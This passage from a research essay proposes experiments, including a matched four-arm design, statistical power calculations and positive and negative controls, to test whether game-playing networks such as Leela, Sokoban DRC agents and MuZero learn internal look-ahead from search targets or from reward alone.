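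This test closely follows devaluation, because the network learns the new fact separately from the choice it should affect. Before counting a failure, the experimenters should check that the network responds correctly to the marker on immediate moves. The Leela and Sokoban studies described earlier did not include such a test.

### Networks whose answers are known

All of these measures could fail without anyone noticing, so the experimenters should first test them on networks whose look-ahead they already know. A positive control is a network that certainly searches. The easiest way to make one is to train a network on the steps of a search, written out as text.

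In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) did this with $A^*$, an algorithm that finds shortest routes by exploring the most promising positions first. They recorded every position that $A^*$ added to its list of positions to explore or finished exploring, and trained a transformer to write out this record followed by the solution. In mazes, such networks needed only a tenth of the training examples to outperform much larger networks trained on solutions alone. The researchers then trained the network further on its own shorter successful searches. The resulting network, Searchformer, found optimal solutions to 93.7% of new Sokoban levels with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than $A^*$.

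Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A network trained on written-out searches, including dead ends, solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the same network trained only on correct solutions. The team also measured the overlap between the states the network visited and those visited by each search program that had produced its training examples. The average overlap ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, so the network had not simply adopted one program's procedure.

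Training on search steps doesn't always help. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, repeated the comparison but gave both networks the same amount of computation at test time. The network trained on solutions used its share for many independent attempts. It beat the network trained on searches at Countdown but lost at Sudoku. On Countdown, the search-trained network tended to make many mistakes on the problems where the depth-first search it had learned from also made many, whereas the solution-trained network solved a noticeably different set. Copying a procedure from the training data thus left a recognisable trace, but we shouldn't expect to find the same trace in Leela, because its labels contain only answers.

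Other studies vary how much searching the examples contain. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on solutions with a set number of backtracks, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The solver backtracks when it enters a wrong branch and returns. The table shows the final accuracy of their main model, which has 3 billion parameters. Arc-1D is a puzzle about finding the rule that transforms a row of cells.

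| Backtracks per example | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| One | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

The best number of backtracks was higher for harder tasks. The Sudoku column probably also reflects unstable training, because a larger model scored 11.8%, 20.8%, 32.1% and 28.0% in the same four conditions. As a control, Cai and colleagues shuffled the best examples so that each problem kept the same format but came with the solution to a different problem. Reinforcement learning then achieved almost nothing, so the format of a search wasn't enough.

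With reinforcement learning alone, the model mostly produced answers without backtracking, and on Sudoku its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount it received for correct formatting. This is weak evidence about what reward can produce, because the model had already learned from a huge amount of text. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that training on shortest-path examples does not change the model's behavior in states where a solver would need to turn back, because the examples never visit those states.

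*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) made written search easy to measure in chess. The models learned from human games, then from trees of possible continuations, and finally from a reward for solving puzzles. During the last stage, the trees they wrote became wider but hardly any deeper, and the models still had trouble finding lines longer than five moves. Measures of look-ahead should therefore report the number of alternatives separately from the depth.

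These networks have one serious limitation as positive controls, which is that they write out their search. A network that writes down each step may need to work out only the next one, so a probe for distant moves could correctly find nothing. Qin and colleagues trained one network on searches with an intermediate step left out, so it had to work out that step internally. It did about as well as the network trained on solutions. Experimenters could extend this approach by leaving out one, two or three steps to build networks that need known amounts of internal look-ahead, then check whether the probes and patches detect the difference.

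A negative control should play reasonably well without looking ahead. One could train the same architecture on labels computed from a fixed list of short-range patterns. The corridor model from Razlighi's team that learned only the first step behaved much like such a control. A harder version would add multi-move chess tactics to the list, like those the critic of the Leela study described. If probing and patching gave positive results on the control too, those measures could not distinguish pattern matching from look-ahead, and the comparison would have to rely on the marked-square test.

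### Equal training and equal strength

Suppose the search-trained arm shows more look-ahead after a million games but also plays much better. The search labels might have produced look-ahead specifically, or they might have sped up all learning. Comparing the arms after equal training can't separate these explanations.

The experimenters can save copies of every network throughout training and also compare copies that play equally well. They have to define playing strength carefully, because two arms could have equal ratings under one way of choosing moves and very different ratings under another. Sandmann and colleagues rated Leela's full network at 2,268 Elo when it always played its most probable move, but at 1,367 when it drew moves at random according to their probabilities. Ordinary games are a better basis for matching the arms than tactical puzzles, because matching on puzzles might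 remove the difference under study.

Comparing networks at equal strength can hide the effect of search labels. If the labels make a network stronger by teaching it to look ahead, the comparison matches an early saved copy from one arm with a late copy from the other. Neither comparison is enough alone. Plotting look-ahead against strength for all the saved copies would show whether one arm looks ahead more at every level of play or just reaches the same level sooner.

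The arms also need equivalent starting points. Shen and colleagues found that a model's loss before reinforcement learning strongly predicted its puzzle score afterwards, with an absolute rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. An arm that starts from a better network would therefore probably finish ahead whatever its labels. In a test of emergent planning, the reward arm should start from random weights, because earlier training on games or solutions could already have taught it to look ahead.

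### Counting training runs

Testing one network on ten thousand puzzles reveals little about the training method, because another run with a different random start might produce a different network. Bush and colleagues trained each probe from five random starts, which shows how much the probes vary, but they used the same agent for all of them.

Suppose the average patching effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the effect in individual puzzles varies by 1.5 within a run. With five runs and 10,000 puzzles per run, the standard error of an arm's average is

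$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{5} + \frac{1.5^2}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.134$$

Almost all of this comes from the first term, so using ten times as many puzzles would barely change it. Treating the 50,000 results as independent would give a standard error of about 0.007, roughly 20 times too small. The training run is therefore the unit of analysis, and each run should contribute one number per measure.

Lehnert and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, which is a common number in machine learning. Five runs per arm can reveal only large differences. Let the true difference between two arms be one standard deviation of the variation between runs. A standard two-sided t-test at the 5% level then has these chances of detecting it:

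| Runs per arm | Chance of detecting the difference | Smallest observed difference that counts as significant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 29% | 1.46 standard deviations |
| 17 | about 80% | 0.70 standard deviations |

The last column is the test's critical value multiplied by $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of runs per arm. With $n = 5$, this is $2.31 \times 0.63 \approx 1.46$. An experiment of this size would usually miss the effect, and when it did detect it, would tend to overestimate it by about half or more. Five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about two standard deviations.

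Seventeen runs per arm can take a lot of computing time. Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 GPU-hours for a model with 50 million parameters, so 34 runs would take about 5,400 GPU-hours. Pairing each run in one arm with a run in the other that has the same starting weights and order of positions could reduce the number needed. If the correlation between paired runs were 0.5, about ten pairs would be enough. But the different labels might soon make the paired networks diverge, so a small pilot should measure the correlation first.

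The experimenters also need to name one main measure in advance. With four independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

If the arms show no significant difference, what we can conclude depends on the confidence interval. With five runs per arm and an observed difference of exactly zero, the 95% interval still extends about 1.46 standard deviations in each direction, so a large effect is still possible. With 17 runs per arm it extends about 0.70, which would rule out a difference of one standard deviation but not half a standard deviation. The experimenters should decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, and claim that the arms are similar only if the whole interval falls within that range.

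Researchers would need more evidence to conclude that networks in the reward arm don't look ahead. The same measures must have detected look-ahead in the positive controls, and the reward-trained networks must play well enough to benefit from look-ahead. Even then, a failed probe shows only that the network doesn't store future moves in the form the researchers guessed. If the network still passed the marked-square test, it would more likely be looking ahead in some other form.

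## Training the same network with and without search targets

Leela learned from search and the Sokoban agents learned from reward, but they also differ in nearly every other respect, so comparing them directly cannot isolate the effect of learning from search.

| | Leela's T82 network | Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Chess | Sokoban |
| Opponent | Yes | None |
| Architecture | Transformer, 15 layers with separate weights | DRC(3,3), three convolutional layers that run three times per move |
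| Recurrence | None | Within each move and between moves |
| Training signal for the policy | Each move's share of the search visits | Reward |
| Positions seen in training | Self-play games in which a search chose the moves | Levels played by the agent's own policy |
| Strength | About 2,290 Elo without search | Solves 97.3% of unseen levels |
| Measures of look-ahead | Patching, ablation and a probe for one later move, on selected puzzles | Probes on every square, steering and extra thinking time, on ordinary and hand-built levels |

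The two networks differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference causes a given result. If Leela turned out to look further ahead than the Sokoban agent, the search labels might be the reason, but so might the presence of an opponent, the size of the network or the choice of puzzles.

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) removed one of these differences by training four kinds of agent on Sokoban for 25 million moves each. MuZero and Thinker search with a learned model. The other two were a DRC and IMPALA, which learns from reward and here used a convolutional network without memory. They then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five moves. For MuZero, accuracy rose from 40% to 87% when the predictor was also given the agent's plan. Giving it the internal activations of the DRC or IMPALA helped only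 moderately. However, MuZero's plan was the sequence of moves its search program had visited most, so this result describes the search program rather than the network that learned from it. The four agents also had different architectures.

### Changing only the policy target

A matched design would train pairs of networks with the same architecture, starting weights, game and optimizer. Both networks would minimise the same loss,

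$$L = -\sum_a y(a\mid s)\,\log p_\theta(a\mid s) + L_{\text{value}}$$

and only the policy target $y$ would differ. In the search arm, $y$ is each move's share of the visits. In the reward arm, $y$ has to come from the results of games, with no search behind it.

An ordinary policy gradient doesn't quite fit this form, because it has no target distribution. KLENT, the search-free algorithm from Ota and colleagues, does. Its target is

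$$y(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\exp\left(\frac{Q_\theta(s,a)+\beta\log p_\theta(a\mid s)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

Here $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the network's own estimate of the final result after move $a$, which it learns from games it has played, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, limits how far the target moves from the current policy. The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.03, keeps some probability on several moves.

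In the earlier position, the two moves have true values of −0.5 and +0.5. If the network estimates both correctly and the policy gives the better move a probability of 0.2, the KLENT target gives it 0.999, compared with 0.85 from the 800-simulation search in that example. Even if the policy gives it only 0.01, the target is 0.985, whereas the expected policy-gradient update was about 0.01. A target computed from reward can therefore favor the better move at least as strongly as a search target does.

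Without search targets, the network has to estimate the action values without playing the moves out. Suppose the better move is a sacrifice, but the network misjudges it and gives it a value of −0.5 and the alternative 0. If the policy gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.2, its target is 0.007, so training would push the network away from the right move. A search can play the sacrifice on its simulated board and find the win. The two arms differ mainly in where their action values come from, which is close to the difference we want to test.

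The policy and value outputs share most of their layers, so if one arm learns its values from final results and the other from something else, those layers could develop differently for reasons unrelated to the policy labels. The simplest solution is to give both arms the same outputs, including $Q_\theta$, and compute their value targets the same way.

### Separating the labels from the positions

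Replacing search-guided self-play with self-play on reward changes both the training labels and the positions the network trains on. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes how both affect a network meant to play without search. Visit shares are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search afterwards. Because search chose the moves in the training games, the raw policy reaches different positions when it plays alone.

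They took BT4, the strong Leela network described earlier, and trained it further on self-play results without any search. After 2,000 steps, puzzle accuracy had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and their best-rated version had gained about 17 Elo. This doesn't test whether reward alone produces look-ahead, because the network started from search-trained weights and the team measured only its outputs. As a control, they trained the same network on puzzle solutions for the same number of steps. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo. The team attributes the fall to training on a fixed set of positions instead of positions from the network's own play. The labels were different too, so the control only suggests that the choice of positions matters.

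To separate the two routes, an experimenter can cross them:

| | A search chooses the moves played | The raw policy chooses the moves played |
|---|---|---|
| Search target | Arm A: AlphaZero's usual training | Arm B: the search labels each position but doesn't choose the move |
| Reward target | Arm C: the search supplies positions but no labels | Arm D: reward alone |

Suppose a measure of look-ahead averages 60 in arm A, 30 in arm B, 30 in arm C and 20 in arm D. Someone who ran only A and D would find a difference of 40 and might attribute all of it to the labels. With all four arms, we can see that search labels add 30 points on positions chosen by search and 10 on the others, an average of 20. The choice of positions also adds 20 on average. The two effects reinforce each other, as they would if search labels taught look-ahead mainly in the sharp positions that search tends to reach.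 Because each average uses every arm, about nine runs per arm would detect an average effect as reliably as 17 per arm in a two-arm comparison. Detecting the reinforcement would take many more runs.

In arm C, the agent can still learn to copy the search through the training data. If a search plays the moves and the agent reinforces whatever wins, it learns to repeat the search's moves. The usual correction multiplies each update by the probability the policy gave the move, divided by the probability with which the search chose it. Miłosz and colleagues cap this weight at 1. For a move that the search plays 90% of the time and the policy 5% of the time, the weight is about 0.06. This removes most of the search's influence, but also most of what the agent could have learned from the move.

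The results of these games would also reflect the search's strong play after the position in question. A cleaner design would use the search only to reach a position, then let the raw policy play on and learn from its own results. This requires a simulator that can restart from any position, which is easy to provide for chess or Sokoban.

Search can also enter a reward arm in less obvious ways. The version of BT4 that gained the most strength was penalized for dropping moves that the original network rated highly. In a controlled comparison, that penalty would amount to a search label, because the original network learned those ratings from search. But some term that encourages exploration is necessary. When the team removed all such terms, the network's self-play collapsed until one four-move opening line had 99.9% of the probability. KLENT's $\alpha$ term encourages exploration without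 relying on any search-trained network.

### A four-arm experiment in Sokoban

Sokoban is probably the best place to try this design, because researchers already know how to find plans inside a DRC. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban (2024)* also includes publicly available trained models and analysis tools. The proposal below uses numbers from existing experiments where possible.

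1. Create a DRC(3,3) with random weights and copy it into all four arms. Repeat this with new random weights for each set of four runs.
2. Train every copy for 50 million moves on the same Boxoban levels, with the same optimizer and rewards. Bush and colleagues found that plans, and a benefit from extra thinking time, both appear within this period.
3. In arms A and B, label each position with a teacher search that uses the true rules and 100 simulations, the number that Chung and colleagues used for MuZero.
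4. In arms C and D, compute the target with the KLENT formula, using returns from the raw policy's own play.
5. Let the search choose the moves in arm A, and give arm C the positions that arm A reached. Let the raw policy choose the moves in arms B and D.
6. Save every network at regular intervals and run the same tests on all of them.

The DRC has a memory, so the search has to store a copy of that memory at every position in its tree, or the network would evaluate simulated positions with the wrong history. For the same reason, the network in arm C should first process the moves that led to the position. The experimenters would also have to rescale Sokoban returns before using selection constants designed for values between −1 and +1, as in chess. With Guez and colleagues' rewards, an agent can earn almost 14 points on a level that starts with no box on a target.

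Search would take most of the compute. At 100 simulations for each of 50 million moves, arms A and B would each need around 5 billion network evaluations per run. Arm C needs no extra search if it reuses arm A's positions.

A network can learn Sokoban from search targets. *ExPoSe* (2022) used expert iteration, the loop of search and imitation described earlier, to train a policy and a value function on Boxoban. But that network first trained on data from $A^*$ search instead of starting from random weights. An experimenter would have to omit this pretraining here because it would put search labels into every arm. A small pilot could show whether the search arms still learn without it. The pilot should also check that KLENT works in Sokoban, because the formula requires only a finite set of actions, but Ota and colleagues designed and tested it on two-player games. A few extra runs with the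 ordinary policy gradient would show whether the KLENT target itself changes how the DRC plans.

The hypotheses make these predictions for networks that solve about the same share of levels:

| Hypothesis | Arm A: search target, search positions | Arm B: search target, own positions | Arm C: reward target, search positions | Arm D: reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search labels are needed | Plans | Plans | Little or no planning | Little or no planning |
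| Positions chosen by search are needed | Plans | Little or no planning | Plans | Little or no planning |
| The task suffices | Plans | Plans | Plans | Plans |
| Repeated computation is what matters | Plans | Plans | Plans | Plans |
| There are only multi-move patterns | Probes succeed, changed-world tests fail | Same as A | Same as A | Same as A |

Arm D nearly repeats the experiment of Bush and colleagues, so we should expect its network to plan. That makes the first two hypotheses almost certainly false for this network, and the experiment would mostly measure how much the search labels add. The labels might make plans appear earlier in training or reach further ahead. They might also change the kind of planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* concludes, with low confidence, that a reward-trained DRC does not generate several plans and pick the one with the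 highest predicted value. If the network in arm A did this and the one in arm D didn't, that would be more interesting than a few extra points of probe accuracy.

To find out whether search labels are ever necessary, the experimenters should repeat the four arms with a network that may not learn to plan from reward. A ResNet is the obvious choice because Bush and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that theirs plans, and the 2024 Sokoban paper reports that only one of its main findings about the DRC also holds for a ResNet. Running both architectures would also separate the task hypothesis from the repeated-computation hypothesis, which make the same predictions for the DRC. If planning depends on repeated computation, the ResNet should plan little in all four arms.

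### KLENT against AlphaZero

No published study seems to have run even the two-arm version of this experiment and then tested both networks for internal look-ahead. Two papers from 2026 use similar training setups, but both compare how well the resulting agents play or evaluate positions.

Ota and colleagues compared KLENT with AlphaZero and several other algorithms on Animal Shogi, Gardner Chess (played on a 5×5 board), 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello. They measured training by the number of simulator evaluations, which includes both the moves played and the moves simulated during search. KLENT needed 75 million evaluations to reach an average win rate of 50% against fixed opponents. Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant designed for small searches and the strongest of the other algorithms in these tests, needed 300 million. All the agents played without search when their win rates were measured, so the results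 compare raw policies, which is the comparison a study of look-ahead would need.

KLENT was clearly more efficient than the search-based methods in Go and Hex, where positions have about 42 and 91 legal moves on average, and roughly as efficient in Animal Shogi and Gardner Chess, where the average is below ten. A search has to spread its simulations over all the plausible moves, so it needs more compute in games with many of them.

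AlphaZero's efficiency also depends on its search budget, so the team varied that budget in 9×9 Go. The table gives win rates against a fixed opponent.

| Training method | After 200 million evaluations | After 800 million | After 4,000 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2 simulations per move | 7% | 8% | 19% |
| AlphaZero, 4 simulations | 16% | 61% | 86% |
| AlphaZero, 8 simulations | 20% | 69% | 85% |
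| AlphaZero, 16 simulations | 15% | 57% | 89% |
| AlphaZero, 32 simulations | 6% | 34% | 83% |
| AlphaZero, 64 simulations | 5% | 15% | 67% |
| KLENT, no search | 53% | 89% | Not reported |

The larger searches look bad partly because the table fixes the number of evaluations at 800 million. That allows only about 12 million moves of self-play with 64 simulations per move, compared with about 270 million with 2 simulations. The table is therefore a fair measure of efficiency, but it doesn't isolate the effect of more search on the labels.

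Every method used the same ResNet with six blocks and 128 channels, the same batch size and the same optimizer. But AlphaZero's network had an output for the value of a position, while KLENT's had one for the value of each move. KLENT also learned its values from $\lambda$-returns, which blend the final result with the network's own later estimates, while AlphaZero used only final results. KLENT learned less efficiently when it was trained on final results instead, especially in Go and Hex. So some of its lead probably comes from its value targets rather than from removing search from the policy targets.

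Ota and colleagues did not examine what their networks compute, but their results include a pair of networks that would be useful for doing so. In 9×9 Go, AlphaZero with 16 simulations after 4,000 million evaluations and KLENT after 800 million both win 89% of their games against the same opponent. They have the same backbone and roughly equal strength, and only AlphaZero learned from search targets. Probing this pair wouldn't be a clean test, given the differences in value training and positions, but it would be much better controlled than comparing Leela with a Sokoban agent.

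### Value learning with one step of look-ahead

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, controlled their comparison more tightly. They trained a network that only evaluates positions. The target for a position $s$ is

$$y(s) = \max_a\left[R(s,a) - \gamma V(f(s,a))\right]$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the position after move $a$, $R$ is the result if that move ends the game, $V$ is the network's current estimate, and $\gamma$ is a discount for later results. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. To play, the agent tries every legal move on a simulated board and picks the one that leaves the opponent worst off.

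The team trained this agent and AlphaZero with the same code and backbone, except that AlphaZero also had a policy output. Both made 2.4 million gradient updates on the same number of training examples. The team ran the value-learning agent 20 times on each game and AlphaZero five times with each search budget (32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 simulations).

The study used Connect Four and 7×7 Hex because perfect solvers exist for both, so each network could be compared with the correct answers as well as with other players. Value error is the average gap between the network's estimate and the true value. Regret is how much worse a chosen move is than the best one; turning a win into a draw has a regret of 1.

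The value-learning agent had a lower value error than AlphaZero in both games, whatever AlphaZero's search budget. In Hex it also had lower regret than every version of AlphaZero, and in Connect Four its regret was close to that of the best version. On a scale from −1 to +1, it scored −0.09 against the 512-simulation AlphaZero in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex. AlphaZero searched during these matches, while the value-learning agent evaluated at most 7 positions per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

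Computing the target involves generating every next position from the rules and comparing them, which is a search one move deep, so this arm is not reward-only. Information from further ahead also reaches the network, because the values used in the target come from a network trained in earlier rounds of the same procedure. If the values were exact, information about a forced win five moves away would reach the current position within five rounds. This experiment therefore compares deep search at each training position with shallow search over many rounds. The value targets also differ. AlphaZero learned from the results of games that included exploratory moves, and that alone might explain some of its larger value error.

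The agent has no raw policy either. It chooses every move by applying the rules for one step, so a study of its internals would have to test whether the value network looks ahead from the positions it evaluates. Boige and colleagues didn't examine the internals of their networks.

Their setup would still suit a matched experiment. Their Connect Four solver gives the number of moves to the end of the game as well as the winner, so researchers could sort test positions by how far ahead a network has to look. Training is also fast. On a single graphics card, usually an old consumer model, the value-learning agent took about two hours and AlphaZero with 32 simulations took about three, so 17 runs of each would take about 85 hours. However, the network flattens the board into one list of numbers, so its later layers have no activations that belong to particular squares. A small convolutional network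 or transformer would be easier to patch but would take longer to train.

### Fixed labels on human games

Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks on positions from human games, using labels from Stockfish. These networks were not part of a matched experiment, but they are closest to arm B. Their training also differs from AlphaZero's because the labels were fixed from the start. Training a network to imitate Stockfish doesn't improve Stockfish, so the labels don't gradually get better as they do in self-play.

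In the same tournament, the largest of these networks scored 2,299 Elo and Leela's raw policy scored 2,292. If tests found look-ahead in both, that would suggest look-ahead can develop without a search choosing the training positions. Ruoss and colleagues didn't run such tests, but they have released their networks, so someone could run them without any new training.

The network rated 2,299 takes a position and a candidate move as input, so it has to run once for every legal move. Because the first move is already in its input, it has one fewer move to work out than Leela's policy, which complicates the comparison even though their ratings are equal. The team also trained networks to output Stockfish's preferred move directly, and one of these would be a fairer comparison.

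Researchers could also build a matched pair from the same 10 million human games by training one network on Stockfish's labels and another on how each game ended, using identical positions for both. But human players look ahead too, and their plans affect both the positions and the results. A network trained on the results would have no search labels, but its data would still reflect human planning, so self-play is the better choice for testing whether planning can emerge from reward.

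### Whether reward can produce networks of equal strength

The practical objection to all of these designs is that reward alone may not produce a network strong enough for a fair comparison.

The fine-tuning experiment by Miłosz and colleagues shows why this worry is serious. They took the positions in a large puzzle set where the original network chose the wrong move and checked how often training on reward corrected the move.

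| Probability the original network gave the right move | Positions | Corrected after training on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | None |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

We would expect this pattern from the earlier two-move calculation, and it suggests that surprising sacrifices are hard to learn from reward. But positions in the top row may also be harder for other reasons, and 2,000 steps is a short training run.

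Many reward-based algorithms fail in board games. In 9×9 Go, Ota and colleagues also tested GRPO, a policy-gradient method popular for language models, and the established methods Discrete SAC and V-MPO. None of them won more than 1% of games after 800 million evaluations. Training the reward arm with one of these methods would have given no evidence about look-ahead.

KLENT's results show that this weakness isn't inherent in learning without search. KLENT reached AlphaZero's strength in 9×9 Go with about a fifth of the training budget. In 19×19 Go, with a 20-block ResNet and equal training budgets, it won every game against AlphaZero when both searched during the match. I therefore think the objection has little force for board games of moderate size. It hardly arose in Sokoban, where reward-trained DRCs already solve nearly all of their levels.

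These results may not extend to full chess, which none of the experiments tested. The closest game was Gardner Chess, where KLENT and the search-based methods were about equally efficient, with far smaller networks than Leela's. Ota and colleagues also caution that efficient learning on a limited budget does not guarantee the best final strength. Boige and colleagues did not test any form of chess. Their value-learning agent lost to a search-based opponent on Othello and 9×9 Go, although that opponent played better when the researchers replaced its value estimates with the agent's.

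The networks in a chess experiment may not need to be as strong as Leela. The experiment needs a search-trained network that looks ahead and a reward-trained network that plays equally well. Researchers could apply the tests used on Leela to progressively weaker search-trained networks, find the weakest one that still shows look-ahead, and use its rating as the target for the reward-trained network.

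## What agents that search with a learned model can show

The searches used to train AlphaZero and Leela relied on an exact copy of the rules. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learns its own model of the game from experience and still matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero's designers removed the rules but kept the search program, and MuZero's policy trains on that program's visit counts. Any look-ahead in its raw policy could therefore be copied search, as in Leela, rather than planning that emerged from reward. Other agents do without more of the supplied parts, and comparing them could show which part look-ahead depends on.

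### How MuZero searches and learns

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three functions that train together:

- The encoder, $s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t)$, turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function, $(r^k, s^k) = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k)$, takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
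- The prediction function, $(\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f_\theta(s^k)$, gives a policy and a value for a hidden state.

The superscript counts imagined moves. In the knight-and-rook puzzle, the encoder would turn the board into $s^0$. To consider the knight's move to g6, the search applies the dynamics function to $s^0$ and that move, which gives $s^1$. The prediction function then supplies probabilities for Black's replies and a value. The search next applies the dynamics function to $s^1$ and the pawn's capture, which gives $s^2$, without working out where the pieces would stand after either move.

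Otherwise the tree search follows the same steps as AlphaZero's. MuZero's search uses the rules only at the root, to exclude illegal moves. Deeper in the tree, it can try illegal moves and continue past the end of the game, although the network soon learns to give very low probabilities to moves that never occur in its training games.

For training, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and the next five moves. The encoder receives the observations only up to that position, and the dynamics function has to follow the five moves from there. The loss adds up the errors at every step:

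$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Bigl[\,E_{\text{policy}}\bigl(\mathbf{p}^k, \boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}\bigr) + E_{\text{value}}\bigl(v^k, z_{t+k}\bigr) + E_{\text{reward}}\bigl(r^k, u_{t+k}\bigr)\Bigr] + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The bracketed terms compare the predicted policy with the visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ from the search MuZero ran when it reached that later position, the predicted value with a target $z$, and the predicted reward with the real reward $u$. In board games, $z$ is the final result and there is no reward term. In Atari games, $z$ combines the next ten rewards with the search's estimate of the rewards after that, so these value targets also come partly from search.

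MuZero's loss does not compare hidden states with the real board. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a theoretical study of a simpler control problem, lists this implicit way of learning the dynamics as a defining feature of MuZero's method.

The imagined steps also affect the raw policy, which is $f_\theta$ applied directly to $s^0$. Errors at the later steps pass back through the dynamics function into the encoder, so the encoder learns to store information that matters up to five moves later. In the chessboard experiments by Razlighi and colleagues, a network that learned the whole continuation also chose somewhat better first moves. MuZero receives the later moves as input and doesn't have to produce them, so the effect could be weaker. Even so, AlphaZero and MuZero differ in more than where their rules come from.

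### What the designers supply

Two other agents fall between MuZero and agents with no model. The agent in *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) looks one move ahead with a learned model to compute its training targets, but plays from its raw policy. The agent in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) is trained on reward and chooses for itself how to use a learned model.

MCTSnets should have its own row. An MCTSnet learns how to search, but it learns this from the true rules and from moves that an ordinary tree search chose.

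| Agent | Model of the game | Search procedure | Search targets for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTSnets | True rules | Supplied tree structure; the network learns where to search and how to combine results | Moves chosen by a search with about 2,000 simulations |
| AlphaZero | True rules | Supplied tree search | Visit shares |
| MuZero | Learned, except for legal moves at the root | Supplied tree search | Visit shares |
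| Muesli | Learned | Supplied, but only one step deep and only in training | Policy computed from the one-step search |
| Thinker | Learned | Supplied way of moving through a tree; the agent learns which moves to explore | None for the agent that acts |
| Model-free agents, such as the DRC | None | None | None |

Each pair of neighboring rows suggests an experiment, provided that everything else is the same.

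MCTSnets and AlphaZero both use true rules and search labels, so comparing them can't show whether look-ahead requires search labels. The comparison could show whether a network with a built-in search still learns to look ahead in its other layers. Comparing AlphaZero with MuZero tests whether look-ahead depends on being given the rules, but both of these also use search labels.

Comparing MuZero with Muesli partly tests the hypothesis that search labels are needed, because Muesli replaces MuZero's deep search with a single step. Thinker has no search target, so comparing it with Muesli tests whether the task is enough to produce planning when the agent has a model to consult. Comparing Thinker with a model-free agent tests whether planning learned from reward depends on having that model. This last comparison also involves the repeated-computation hypothesis, because Thinker normally runs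 its network 20 times per real move.

Researchers have run versions of several of these comparisons, but they measured scores and changed other things as well.

### MuZero with less search, or none

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network on the Atari game Ms. Pacman with 50 simulations per move. They tested it with other numbers of simulations and with no search, playing the raw policy's top move. The network played better with search than without it throughout training. They also trained a network on Go with 800 simulations per move and varied the number during play. Longer searches helped much more in Go than in Ms. Pacman, and the benefit persisted throughout training.

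Across all 57 Atari games, the fully trained agents improved only slightly with more search, up to about 100 simulations. They still did well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the raw policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the raw policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

The scores support this only if "benefits" means good moves. The raw policy was trained to match the search's choices, so it should score well whether it looks ahead or relies on patterns. A small gap between scores with and without search could occur because the raw policy does its own look-ahead, because the game needs little look-ahead, or because the learned model is too inaccurate for the search to add much.

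Another of their experiments comes closer to comparing learning from search with learning from reward. They kept the network size and amount of training the same on Ms. Pacman but replaced MuZero's loss with Q-learning, a model-free method that learns the value of each action from rewards. This agent used no search in training or play. It learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score.

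Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that search provides a stronger learning signal. The swap also removed the imagined steps and changed the network's outputs and the positions it trained on, so it resembles comparing arms A and D of the four-arm design without the two arms between them.

### How accurate the learned model is

If MuZero's model were as good as the true rules, its search targets would contain much the same information as AlphaZero's. In Go the model seems to come close, since MuZero played as well as AlphaZero did with the true rules, even with ten seconds of search per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training.

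The model does worse in other environments. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They measured how wrong the model was about the total reward from a sequence of $h$ actions:

$$\left|\,\sum_{k=1}^{h} \gamma^{k-1}\left(u_{t+k} - r_t^{k}\right)\right|$$

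Here $u$ is the real reward, $r$ the predicted one, and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. The model was very accurate over short horizons, but its errors grew with $h$, even for actions typical of the agent that collected the training data. They also grew as the actions became less likely under the agent's policy. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were particularly poor at evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later.

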